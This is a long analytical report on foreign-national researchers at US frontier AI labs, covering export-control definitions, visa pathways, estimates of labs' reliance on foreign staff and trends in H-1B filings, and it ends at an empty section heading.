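# Foreign-national technical staff at frontier AI labs and the risk of nationality-based access rules

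## Who counts as a foreign national at an AI lab?

In this report, a foreign national is anyone who is not a US citizen. The term covers many researchers and engineers at frontier AI labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some hold temporary visas and others are permanent residents. Colleagues who came from abroad but have since become US citizens are not foreign nationals. A nationality-based access rule uses citizenship or immigration status to decide who may use or work on a model, and its wording determines which of these groups it restricts.

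On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own employees in the United States, could access the models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls 18 days later (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), but by then immigration status had become a possible condition of working on a model.

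Mayer Brown describes the order as covering any "foreign person", while Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says "any foreign national". Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a glossary of export-control terms, notes that people often use the two as synonyms. In everyday English, however, "foreign national" includes green card holders, refugees and people with asylum, whom the export-control term "foreign person" excludes.

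### Five groups

Foreign-born people were born outside the United States and were not citizens at birth. Someone who arrived at four and naturalised at twenty is still foreign-born. Non-citizens are what people usually mean by "foreign nationals", and a person stops being one on the day they naturalise. Visa holders, as the term is loosely used in public debate, are non-citizens whom the government has admitted for a limited time and purpose, such as study or a particular job. Permanent residents are non-citizens with a green card, who may stay indefinitely and work for almost any employer.

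US export law, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 4801. Definitions*, applies the term "foreign person" to any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces the export rules, explains in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that protected individuals include refugees and people with asylum. The rules cover everyone else from abroad, including tourists, sailors and airline staff, whatever their visa. They also cover people outside the US, such as a British engineer who works in a lab's London office and has no US visa.

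Counts of immigrants or international students are a poor guide to how many AI lab staff are foreign nationals under export law. The think tank IFP's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) cites a finding that 66 percent of 50 promising American AI startups on a 2019 list had an immigrant founder. That finding classifies founders by origin and doesn't show how many had already become citizens. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) reports that international students made up 80 percent of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at US universities in 2023. This figure excludes citizens and permanent residents, so it comes much closer to the export-law group, but it covers students rather than lab staff.

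### From student visa to citizenship

IFP notes that foreign-born AI workers often arrive as students. They study on an F-1 visa, and the university handles much of the paperwork. After graduating, they can work in the field they studied through Optional Practical Training (OPT). OPT lasts 12 months, and graduates with a qualifying science or engineering degree can add 24 more, according to *Imminent Changes to International Student Visas Will Have Major Impact* (2026), from the legal news site Above the Law. A school official recommends the graduate, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), issues the work permit. Graduates apply for the permit themselves, so they are fairly loosely tied to any one employer, although the 24-month extension requires an employer that signs a training plan.

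OPT became less predictable in 2026. Students could previously stay as long as they kept to their course or training. A DHS rule scheduled for September 15, 2026 replaces this with a fixed end date, at most four years away. Many graduates will therefore need USCIS to approve both an extension of stay and a work permit before they can start a job, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026). In October DHS also proposed charging $70,000 for OPT and another $30,000 for science and engineering graduates, Law360 reported in *DHS Eyes Up To $100K Foreign Student Work Program Fee*.

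When OPT runs out, the usual next step is an H-1B, the main temporary work visa for specialised jobs. It lets the holder work for the employer that petitioned for it. According to Dartmouth's *About H-1B Visas*, it lasts up to three years at a time and six in total, after which the worker must spend a year abroad before the six years can restart, unless a green card case is far enough along to justify an extension.

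The alternative for a strong researcher is the O-1A visa, for people who can show "extraordinary ability" with evidence such as prizes, publications or unusually high pay. Congress set no annual cap on it, so there is no lottery, and the holder can renew it for as long as the work continues. But IFP points out that spouses get no right to work, and that consulates have turned down startup founders who could not show that they did not intend to immigrate.

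Both visas depend on a sponsoring employer, but changing employers is easier on an H-1B. According to Temple University, an H-1B worker can start a new job as soon as the new employer properly files its own petition. An O-1 worker has to wait for the petition to be approved. Anyone who loses the job on either visa generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. DHS was planning in August 2026 to propose eliminating this grace period, according to Drexel University's *DHS to Propose Eliminating the 60 day Grace Period*.

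To sponsor a worker for a green card, most employers must first obtain a labor certification, known as PERM. The employer advertises the job, and the Labor Department certifies that no able, willing and qualified US worker is available at the prevailing wage. The employer then files an immigrant petition with USCIS. Some researchers can skip PERM and petition for themselves, if they have extraordinary ability or USCIS judges their work to be in the national interest.

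Applicants then wait in a queue. Congress limits employment-based green cards to roughly 140,000 a year, including those for family members, and ordinarily lets people from any one country take no more than 7 percent of the total. Because far more than 7 percent of applicants come from India and China, they wait much longer, in some categories a decade or more. The limit is based on country of birth, so a researcher born in Shanghai who has since become a Canadian citizen still waits in the Chinese queue, even though export rules would be applied based on their Canadian citizenship.

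The worker depends less on the sponsor as the wait goes on. A worker who leaves early may have to start PERM again. Once USCIS has approved the immigrant petition and 180 days have passed, a former employer can no longer undo the approval simply by withdrawing the petition, and the worker keeps the same place in the queue, according to the law firm Fredrikson's *USCIS Publishes FAQs on H-1B Nonimmigrant Status*. Near the end, once the worker's own green card application has been pending for 180 days, the worker can take the case to another employer if the job is the same or similar, according to Temple University.

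A green card ends a worker's dependence on a sponsor. Most permanent residents can apply for citizenship after five years, or three if they are married to a citizen. They don't have to apply, and some stay permanent residents for life.

### The steps of one H-1B hire

If a lab wants to keep a graduate whose optional practical training (OPT) is running out, the process in the federal regulation starts with a labor condition application (LCA), in which the employer makes commitments about pay and working conditions (eCFR, *Labor Condition Applications and Requirements for Employers Seeking To Employ Nonimmigrants*). The Labor Department has seven working days to decide and must normally certify any form that is complete and not obviously inaccurate (LegalFix, *Section 655.740*). Nobody examines the worker's qualifications at this stage.

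The Labor Department's published list of LCAs is a convenient but unreliable source for counting foreign workers. The National Foundation for American Policy's percentages imply that Google had about 4,000 certified LCAs for new employment in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025, and Amazon about 4,700. Over the full year, USCIS approved 1,050 petitions for initial employment at Google and 4,644 at Amazon. The periods do not match exactly, and the foundation does not explain the gap at Google, but there is clearly no fixed ratio for converting filings into people.

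A private lab's candidate also has to be selected in a lottery, which usually comes before the LCA. Congress allows 65,000 new H-1Bs a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees. Universities and some non-profits are exempt from the cap. For jobs starting in October 2026, employers registered candidates between March 4 and March 19 at $215 each and could file petitions only for those selected (USCIS, *FY 2027 H-1B Cap Initial Registration Period Opens on March 4*, 2026).

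That lottery was the first to favour higher pay. Each candidate gets one to four entries, depending on which of four official wage levels for the occupation their salary falls into, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Weighted Odds FY2027's High-Stakes H-1B Lottery*. This should help labs that pay well, though even four entries don't guarantee selection. Employers submitted 211,600 registrations, down 38.5 percent from the year before, and 71.5 percent of those selected had advanced US degrees, up from 57 percent, according to the human resources association SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap*. USCIS will hold no second draw, so a candidate who lost in March 2026 has to wait until March 2027. A graduate with the full three years of OPT typically gets three attempts.

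The lab then sends USCIS the petition with the certified LCA attached. USCIS checks that the petition matches the LCA, that the job counts as a specialty occupation and that the person qualifies for it. In 2026, selected employers had until June 30 to file.

The price of this step is in dispute. A presidential proclamation of September 2025 added a $100,000 payment for certain H-1B workers. A federal court struck it down and an appeals court agreed, so the government was not collecting it in late August 2026, according to Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026). Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) reports that the administration has nonetheless extended the restriction through September 2027. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a separate charge of $103,265 on every petition that counts towards the cap.

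The last step is getting a visa, which only some workers need. A worker who is abroad takes the approved petition to a US consulate, where the State Department decides whether to issue a visa. The graduate in this example is already in the country and can ask DHS for a change of status instead. The graduate can then work for years as an H-1B employee without an H-1B visa, and will need one only to return from a trip abroad. IFP warns that renewing a visa on such a trip can take months, which gives staff on temporary visas a reason not to travel.

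### Six colleagues and one rule

Imagine a team of six at an American lab, all working in the same US office.

| Colleague | Foreign-born | Non-citizen | Visa holder | Permanent resident | Foreign person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalised citizen, born in China | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Briton with a green card | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person granted asylum | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
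| Indian on an H-1B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canadian on an O-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Foreign graduate on OPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Everyone on this team is foreign-born, and half are foreign persons. A rule on foreign persons would cover the Indian, the Canadian and the graduate. A rule on "foreign nationals" in the everyday sense would also cover the Briton and the person with asylum. Neither rule would cover the citizen born in China, who would still be included in any tally of Chinese-born researchers at American labs.

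In this office, the three visa holders are also the only foreign persons. (The Canadian is a visa holder only in a loose sense, since Canadians can generally enter on O-1 status without a visa.) The two groups would differ if the team added a colleague in London, or someone in the US office working on a permit while waiting for an asylum decision. Both would be foreign persons without a US visa.

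The entries in the table would also change over time, faster for some people than for others. If the Indian and the Canadian, each born in their country of citizenship, began green card cases in the same month, the Canadian might have the card within a few years and would then stop being a foreign person. The Indian, in the same job and with an equally sound petition, could remain one for a decade or more. A foreign-person rule that names no country would therefore still apply longest to staff born in India and China.

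## How much do the labs depend on foreign-national staff?

Frontier AI labs don't publish the share of their staff who are foreign nationals, or the narrower share who are foreign persons under export law. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), which argues for screening such staff instead of excluding them, confirms that company-level figures are not public. Estimates therefore have to rely on similar groups, mainly researchers who publish leading AI papers. About two-thirds of those who work in the US came from abroad. Some of them now have green cards or citizenship, so foreign persons plausibly make up 20 to 45 percent of a lab's research staff, and a smaller share of its whole payroll. The range is wide because the share of researchers from abroad who are still on temporary visas is a guess.

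### Where leading researchers come from

The most quoted figure is that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET ranked US researchers on their work from 2010 to 2021 by number of papers, by citations, and by h-index, a score that rewards having many well-cited papers. The top 100 on each list included 217 different people, of whom 50 were from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan. Just Security dates the finding to July 2023, but CSET's information on the researchers' careers runs only to September 2022.

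These 217 people differ a lot from the staff of an AI lab. About 74 percent held university posts when they published their work, and most were late in their careers or retired. People with careers that long have had time to naturalise, so the proportion who are still foreign nationals is probably far below 70 percent.

MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, studied a group closer to the people labs hire. Its Global AI Talent Tracker sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and used the country of each researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin. The first edition covered 675 researchers from 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that 31 percent of those at US institutions had a first degree from the United States, 27 percent from China, and 11 percent each from Europe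 and India, so 69 percent had a foreign first degree. They also traced the 100 who had Chinese first degrees and worked at US institutions in 2019, and found 41 of them at US companies in 2025.

For the 2022 conference, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reports that 75 percent of top researchers at US institutions had American or Chinese first degrees. VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* gives the split as 38 percent Chinese and 37 percent American, and puts the share with foreign first degrees at 63 percent. The drop from 69 percent may be noise, because MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 percent for its sample of 867 authors, and a larger one for subgroups such as those in the US.

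The latest edition, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), uses AI tools to classify more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. In this sample, 57 percent had a first degree from a Chinese university and 13 percent from an American one. More of the sampled authors now work in China (41 percent) than in the United States (34 percent). Among US-based researchers, the share with Chinese first degrees rose 4 percentage points from 2022. This increase should not be added to the earlier 38 percent, because the two editions give slightly different figures for 2022.

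The 2025 figures imply that about 66 percent of US-based authors took their first degree abroad. If 13 percent of all authors have American first degrees and 89 percent of those work in the US, then 11.6 percent of all authors have an American first degree and work in the US. Dividing that by the 34 percent of all authors who work in the US gives the share of US-based authors with American first degrees, also about 34 percent.

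First degrees are an imperfect guide to nationality. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, a member of the core team behind OpenAI's video model Sora, who grew up in China but took his first degree at Berkeley and so counts as American talent. The opposite error, counting someone who studied in Beijing and later became a US citizen as Chinese, is probably more common. The 2019 data also include graduate students and classify researchers by the location of their institution's headquarters, so someone in a US company's London office counts as working for a US institution.

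### A tracker with the wrong numbers

Secondary accounts of MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker* conflict, and at least one set of numbers is unreliable. Just Security attributes to MacroPolo the claims that 38 percent of authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences had studied in China, and that 72 percent of China-educated researchers work in the US. Both figures match a web page presented as "Version 3.0" of the tracker. That page also puts the share of China-educated researchers who remain in China at 11 percent, while the Carnegie Endowment's figure for 2025 is 69 percent.

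The same website carries an article under the names of Ma, Sheehan and Zwetsloot (2020), *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, which is dated June 2020 but analyses papers from NeurIPS 2024. Someone has evidently altered the text, so the site's figures cannot be relied on. The 38 percent figure does appear in the genuine data, but as the share of top researchers in the United States who had Chinese degrees in 2022. The worldwide share that year was 47 percent.

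### Students, founders and named teams

The 80 percent figure for graduate students in computer and information sciences is based on immigration status, unlike the conference data. The National Foundation for American Policy (NFAP) puts the share at 75 percent in electrical and computer engineering and 62 percent in mathematics and statistics. But the count includes both master's and doctoral students, and labs hire only a small and unusual part of either group.

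Founder figures are less useful. NFAP's *AI and Immigrants* (2023) used interviews and other information to study the 43 US companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of promising startups. Immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of them (65 percent), and 18 had a founder who first came to the US as an international student. One immigrant founder is enough for a company to count, so the share of immigrants among founders could be well below 65 percent.

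Here are the main counts side by side.

| Source | Group | Date | Who counts as foreign | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 217 leading US researchers | 2022 | Born or educated abroad | 70% |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | NeurIPS authors at US institutions | 2019 | First degree abroad | 69% |
| VnExpress | NeurIPS authors at US institutions | 2022 | First degree abroad | 63% |
| Carnegie Endowment | NeurIPS authors working in the US | 2025 | First degree abroad | About 66% (derived) |
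| National Foundation for American Policy | Graduate students in computer and information sciences | 2023 | No citizenship or green card | 79.7% |
| NFAP | 43 US AI startups | 2023 | At least one immigrant founder | 65% |

Lists of named staff are the most direct evidence about the labs, but they are short and rarely record immigration status. Zhang (2025), on the Chinese business site TMTPost, reports that five of xAI's 12 founding members were of Chinese descent, a category that can include people born in the US. An article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *Karpathy被踢？* (2026), names three people at Anthropic whom it says the June 2026 order would lock out. Andrej Karpathy was born in Slovakia and moved to Canada at 15, Chris Olah is a Canadian co-founder, and Amanda Askell is a Scottish philosopher who writes the document that sets out the values of the company's Claude models.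 The article acknowledges that Karpathy, after more than 15 years in the US, may well have a green card, in which case the export-law definition would not cover him.

### From origin to immigration status

An estimate by MacroPolo helps to separate people's origins from their current status. In *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), MacroPolo estimated that the US would lose nearly 20 percent of its top AI researchers if the government rescinded all international students' visas and they went home. So of the 69 percent with foreign first degrees in 2019, perhaps 20 percentage points were students, almost all of them foreign persons. The other 49 points were people with jobs, some on temporary visas, some with green cards and some naturalised.

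No source gives the share of lab staff who have neither a green card nor US citizenship. If two-thirds of a lab's research staff came from abroad, in line with the conference data, and between one-third and two-thirds of those people still have neither, then foreign persons would be 22 to 44 percent of research staff. The second assumption is a guess. Recent hiring and the long green card queues for people born in India and China raise the true figure, while senior hires with long US careers lower it. The share who are foreign nationals is higher because it also includes green card holders.

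### Anthropic's 219 approvals

Public records on Anthropic allow a rough check. USCIS approved 219 H-1B beneficiaries for the company in fiscal years 2021 to 2026, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, Newsweek, 2026). *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026), which draws on the company's October registration filing with the securities regulator, puts its headcount at about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. The number of approved beneficiaries equals about 4.1 percent of that headcount.

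This is close to an upper limit on the share of staff who hold H-1B status. The true share is probably lower because the 219 covers six years of approvals, and some of those workers will have left or received green cards since. If the count includes extensions, the same person may also appear twice, though the count may miss a few recent hires whose petitions are still pending.

As an estimate of all foreign nationals, 4.1 percent is much too low. It leaves out people on O-1 visas, graduates on OPT, green card holders, staff in overseas offices, and Canadians, Mexicans and Australians on the separate work visas open to them. Leaving out OPT could matter a great deal, because a science graduate hired in 2025 could still be on it and would not yet need an H-1B. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its current staff joined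 after that.

The headcount also includes lawyers, salespeople and other non-research staff. If a third of employees do research or research engineering (an assumption, since the split isn't public), that makes about 1,770 people. A range of 22 to 44 percent would then mean roughly 390 to 790 foreign persons among them. Even if all 219 approvals belong to current researchers, another 170 to 570 people would have to hold other statuses. The lower number is plausible. The higher one would require more than twice as many researchers on O-1, OPT and other statuses as on H-1B, which is possible but makes the lower half of the range seem more likely. A reasonable single guess for Anthropic is 30 percent of research staff, though confidence in it is low. Labs that have grown more slowly could differ considerably.

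### Could Americans fill the jobs?

A lab where 30 percent of researchers are foreign persons depends on them only to the extent that it can't replace them. Losing them would be costly but manageable if qualified Americans were available to hire. But losing even 5 percent of staff could delay a model by months if those who left included foreign researchers leading work that nobody else at the lab understands.

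Foreign staff are probably concentrated in research roles, though the direct evidence is weak. In the National Foundation for American Policy's analysis of labor condition applications for new H-1B jobs in fiscal 2025, 16.5 percent of Meta's applications were for computer and information research scientists, compared with 6.9 percent of Amazon's, 4.4 percent of Google's and 0.8 percent of Microsoft's. But employers choose the job categories, and much AI research involves writing code. Google classified 71 percent of its applications as software developer jobs, so its low figure doesn't show that its foreign hires do little research. All four companies also do a lot of work other than building frontier models.

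Companies and pro-immigration groups argue that the US doesn't produce enough of these people. IFP finds the strongest evidence of a lasting shortage among computer research scientists, whose numbers grew 73 percent between 2015 and 2019 while their average pay rose 27 percent, four times the national rate. When employment and pay both rise that fast, demand is usually growing faster than supply. But those figures predate ChatGPT, and students have had seven years since then to respond to higher pay. Anthropic wrote to the government in 2023 about a "domestic shortage of qualified STEM workers", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*. The company has an obvious interest in wider access to visas.

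Anthropic doesn't fit the Trump administration's opposing view that employers turn to foreign workers because they cost less, and that Americans would take the jobs at a fair wage. When the administration announced the $100,000 H-1B payment in 2025, it said it aimed, among other things, to "address the abuse of the program, stop the undercutting of wages". Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, much of it in stock. That is about $590,000 per person for six months, even at the larger September headcount. The average doesn't compare foreign and American staff in the same role, but it is far more than a company looking for cheap labour would spend.

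A better argument for the domestic-supply view is that labs are small. US universities had about 23,000 citizens and permanent residents in full-time graduate study in computer and information sciences in 2023, and nearly 43,000 when electrical engineering and mathematics are included. Anthropic's workforce is an eighth of that. A lab that paid top salaries and ran its own training could surely find a few hundred capable Americans among those students.

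Whether it could find a few hundred of the same calibre is less clear. Labs compete for the best researchers in the world, and only 13 percent of authors at NeurIPS 2025 had an American first degree. If the Carnegie Endowment's percentages hold for all 25,677 authors, about 3,000 have American first degrees and work in the US, including professors, students and some who are not citizens. Several labs that each needed more than a thousand researchers would quickly exhaust that group. The work doesn't require publishing at NeurIPS, and some excellent engineers have never written a paper. But labs probably could not replace a third of their researchers with Americans within a year or two without accepting weaker teams. They might manage it over a decade, with more students and better training.

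China is sometimes cited as a country that can staff frontier labs from its own universities. A Hoover Institution and Stanford study found that China now produces frontier-model researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad, according to Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*. This shows that foreign experience is not essential, but it is limited evidence that the US could do the same, because Chinese universities gave first degrees to more than four times as many of the NeurIPS 2025 authors as American universities did.

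### If AI does more of the research

Automation could reduce the labs' dependence on foreign nationals within a few years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a plan to build AI that improves AI ("closing the loop") and as a warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails. If AI can do the work of researchers, a lab might need so few people that it could employ only citizens.

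Partial automation may instead make each researcher more valuable. Suppose every project has a part only humans can do, and AI does the rest in almost no time. If AI does half the work, the same researchers can finish twice as many projects. If it does 90 percent, they can finish ten times as many, and losing one researcher means losing ten times as much research as it did before automation. Each researcher's value keeps rising as AI's share grows, until AI can do the whole project and losing a researcher no longer matters.

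This assumes that the lab has enough computing power for all those extra projects. If it doesn't, a smaller team could keep the chips busy and each departure would matter less. It also assumes that researchers are interchangeable, when some choose the experiments and others mostly carry them out. AI is likely to replace the second group first. Foreign staff who mainly write code may therefore become easier to do without, while those who decide what the AI should work on become harder to lose. According to 新智元, Karpathy joined Anthropic to lead a team that uses Claude to speed up research for the next Claude, a job that becomes more valuable under partial automation.

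The labs have not been shrinking so far. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, but by then it also had more than five times as many staff as at the end of 2024. Revenue is a crude measure of what researchers contribute, and much of the hiring may have been in sales or operations. Still, Anthropic told investors in the same filing that immigration limits could hurt its recruiting, which it would have less reason to say if it expected to do without most of its researchers soon.

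## What drives the labs' visa filings?

Anthropic and OpenAI are filing for more H-1B workers while most of the largest technology companies are filing for fewer. Between January and March 2026, the Labor Department certified 59 labor condition applications (LCAs) for Anthropic, up from 10 a year earlier, and 63 for OpenAI, up from 20, according to a Business Insider analysis reported by Business Today. The labs' filings are probably rising mainly because the labs are growing fast from a small base and recruiting people who already hold H-1Bs at other American companies. The more widely discussed $100,000 H-1B fee, which President Trump announced in September 2025, did not apply to most of the people the labs hire, and courts have since blocked it.

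The chip designer Nvidia also filed more. *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (Munis, 2026) found the same split and a small decline at Apple. For scale, the last column below gives the number of new H-1B petitions USCIS approved for each company in fiscal 2025, from the National Foundation for American Policy's list of the 25 largest sponsors.

| Company | LCAs, Jan–Mar 2025 | LCAs, Jan–Mar 2026 | Change | New petitions approved, fiscal 2025 |
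|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | 59 | +490% | Outside the top 25 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 63 | +215% | Outside the top 25 |
| Nvidia | 641 | 765 | +19% | 563 |
| Meta | Not reported | Not reported | −3% | 1,555 |
| Microsoft | Not reported | Not reported | −20% | 1,394 |
| Amazon | Not reported | Not reported | −30% | 4,644 |
| Google | Not reported | Not reported | −64% | 1,050 |

The percentages overstate the labs' importance. Anthropic and OpenAI together added 92 filings. Google averaged about 1,350 LCAs a quarter for new jobs alone in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025, so a 64 percent fall from that level would mean about 860 fewer filings. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a later quarter of 2026, so it isn't clear whether the labs' increase has lasted.

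### What an LCA count measures

An LCA is a poor unit for counting people, because one filing can cover several positions. Ellis' *X.AI LLC*, a page from a company that sells immigration services, lists 78 xAI LCAs covering 594 positions, or about 7.6 per filing. If Anthropic files one LCA per person, xAI may well be sponsoring more people, even though it made only 32 filings in the first part of 2026 and Anthropic made 59 in a single quarter.

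Only 65 of xAI's 237 positions in 2025 (27 percent) were for new H-1B employment, according to Ellis. Another 122, just over half, were for people who already had the visa through a different company, and 50 were for renewals and other changes. These figures count certified positions rather than hires, and an employer may not fill every position it has certified.

Ellis' numbers are a vendor's tabulation and contain errors. The yearly filings add up to 76 instead of 78, and three of them date from 2016 and 2017, before Musk founded xAI in 2023. Ellis also lists xAI as having 52 employees and being founded in 2014, so it has probably mixed xAI's records with those of an older, unrelated business called x.ai. Leaving out the three early filings makes little difference, but the Labor Department's disclosure files are a better source for exact totals.

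Certification doesn't mean that anyone gets a visa, and the number of LCAs per approved worker varies widely between companies. According to the National Foundation for American Policy, the Labor Department certified about 1,240 LCAs for new jobs at Microsoft in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025, while USCIS approved 1,394 new petitions over the full year. Apple had about 1,660 LCAs and 823 approvals. Google had nearly four LCAs for every approval, so the 64 percent fall in its filings could have happened without any drop in hiring.

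Registration for the 2026 H-1B lottery didn't close until March 19, so few companies would have filed LCAs for that year's winners before the end of the month. The January to March filings are probably mostly for transfers, renewals and promotions, and Munis notes that Nvidia's 765 include promoted and transferring employees. This limits how much of the split the fee or the new lottery can explain, because both mainly affect people getting their first H-1B.

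### Growth and job moves

Anthropic's growth explains a large part of the increase in its LCAs. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 at the end of September 2026. If it grew at a steady rate, it had roughly 1,060 in February 2025 and 2,900 in February 2026, or 2.7 times as many. If it had filed at the same rate per employee, 10 LCAs would have become 27.

That leaves 32 filings to explain, though part of the gap may be due to chance in the starting count. A quarterly count of ten can easily be a few above or below the usual rate. If Anthropic's usual rate in early 2025 was 15 a quarter, growth alone would predict about 40 filings a year later. The company may also have switched from filing for several positions at once to filing for each person separately, which would raise the count without any extra hiring.

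A shift towards recruiting experienced people from other companies would also fit the numbers. When an engineer on an H-1B leaves Google for Anthropic, Anthropic has to file an LCA, and Google no longer needs one for that person's next renewal. Such moves would raise the labs' filings and eventually lower Google's without adding any foreign workers to the country. No public data track these moves, but xAI's 122 transfer positions suggest they are common. They can explain only a little of Google's decline, because the labs are so much smaller than Google.

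About two-thirds of the leading AI researchers in the US came from abroad, so almost any rapid expansion of a research team will produce visa filings. Raghu Shivakumar, of the recruitment firm Nexocean, told Business Insider that Anthropic and OpenAI have a "do whatever it takes" attitude to hiring. Shivakumar has a business interest in saying so, but Anthropic's personnel spending is consistent with the claim.

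The National Foundation for American Policy argues that the effort to excel in AI also drives H-1B hiring at large technology companies. It found that more than 80 percent of the LCAs for new jobs at Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple in fiscal 2025 were in occupations connected to AI. But software developers made up 60 percent of the total, and many of them have little to do with AI. The early 2026 figures also fit the argument poorly. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all filed fewer LCAs, even though they were expected to raise their combined spending on AI infrastructure and other capital projects from more than $380 billion in 2025 to nearly $700 billion in 2026.

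### Can labs simply afford the fee?

The labs' filings list high salaries. Ellis counts 542 xAI positions titled "member of technical staff", with salaries from $150,000 to $500,000 a year and a median of $275,000. These are base salaries, which exclude the stock that makes up much of AI researchers' pay. High pay makes a government fee matter less, though it doesn't by itself create a need for foreign workers. At $275,000, a $100,000 fee equals 36 percent of one year's base salary, or 12 percent a year if the employer spreads it over a three-year visa. For a job that pays $90,000, the same fee is more than a year's salary.

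Shivakumar called the fee "a rounding error against the cost of not landing the right researcher". Munis agrees but says it could be a "budget-breaking line item" for a company like Amazon, which sponsors thousands of workers. That is doubtful, because if Amazon had paid the fee for all 4,644 new workers approved in fiscal 2025, it would have paid $464 million, which a company investing on Amazon's scale could afford.

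Whether each hire is worth the extra $100,000 matters more than the total bill. Amazon can often find a similar engineer who is already in the US. It can also place a foreign graduate in an office abroad, an option the National Foundation for American Policy notes for companies with overseas facilities. A lab that wants one particular researcher may have no close substitute and will pay the fee. The fee therefore probably discourages Amazon more than Anthropic, because of whom each company is hiring rather than how many.

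There is little evidence that the labs paid much. Munis' article has a headline saying AI companies are "paying up", but it gives no count of payments. Munis explains that the fee was a one-time charge on new petitions, largely for people coming from overseas. Renewals, extensions and most workers already in the United States were exempt. A lab could hire a graduate on OPT, or an H-1B worker from a competitor, without paying the fee.

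Munis also cites a Wall Street Journal report that companies were avoiding the fee by hiring existing H-1B holders or applying for other visas. Hiring an existing holder adds an LCA, which is consistent with the rise in the labs' filings. O-1 visas don't require an LCA, so greater use of them cannot explain the rise, and the LCA figures understate how many foreign researchers the labs hire.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia welcomed the $100,000 H-1B fee in 2025. Altman said that aligning financial incentives around skilled immigration "seems good", while Huang later acknowledged that his own family could not have afforded the fee. A fee that OpenAI can pay and a new competitor can't gives OpenAI an advantage in hiring. Small firms could lose a lot from being priced out. Munis cites a Richmond Federal Reserve study which found that companies that won H-1B lottery places had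 higher employment and revenue between 2020 and 2023, and were more likely to survive afterwards.

### The weighted lottery and layoffs

The new lottery, which favours candidates in the higher wage tiers for their occupation, probably helps the labs, but it came too late to explain the January to March filings. When the rule was still a proposal, Kraus (2025) argued in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that it would mostly favour seniority. A mid-career event planner who out-earns other event planners could have better odds than a young AI engineer on a much higher salary. Kraus cites an IFP estimate that the rule would raise the median salary of H-1B recipients by only 3 percent.

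The objection depends on young engineers earning about what other junior engineers do, so it is sound for most employers but weaker for frontier labs. A lab that offers a new graduate $275,000 is likely to be paying more than many experienced software developers in the same city earn, which would put the graduate in a high tier. Companies that offer graduates ordinary starting salaries lose out. Sneha Puri, an economist at the Indeed Hiring Lab, told Business Insider that such companies may be less willing to sponsor a new graduate if they think the odds of success are low.

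Labs also gained because many other employers stayed out of the March 2026 lottery, in which registrations fell from 343,981 to 211,600. With 85,000 places available, that drop would have raised the average candidate's odds from about 25 percent to 40 percent even without any weighting. The real odds are somewhat higher in both years because USCIS selects extra candidates to allow for dropouts. If more of the labs' candidates won as a result, the extra LCAs would appear from April on.

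Layoffs are a plausible reason for the decline at large companies. Business Today links Google's 64 percent fall to continuing layoffs in specific teams. A company shrinking a team usually recruits fewer people of every nationality for it, and managers may be wary of sponsoring a foreign worker soon after dismissing an American. But without layoff figures for the same months, the effect of layoffs is hard to separate from changes in how Google files. The fee is a less likely cause of the fall in that quarter, since transfers and renewals were exempt.

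### From the 2025 fee to the 2026 suspensions

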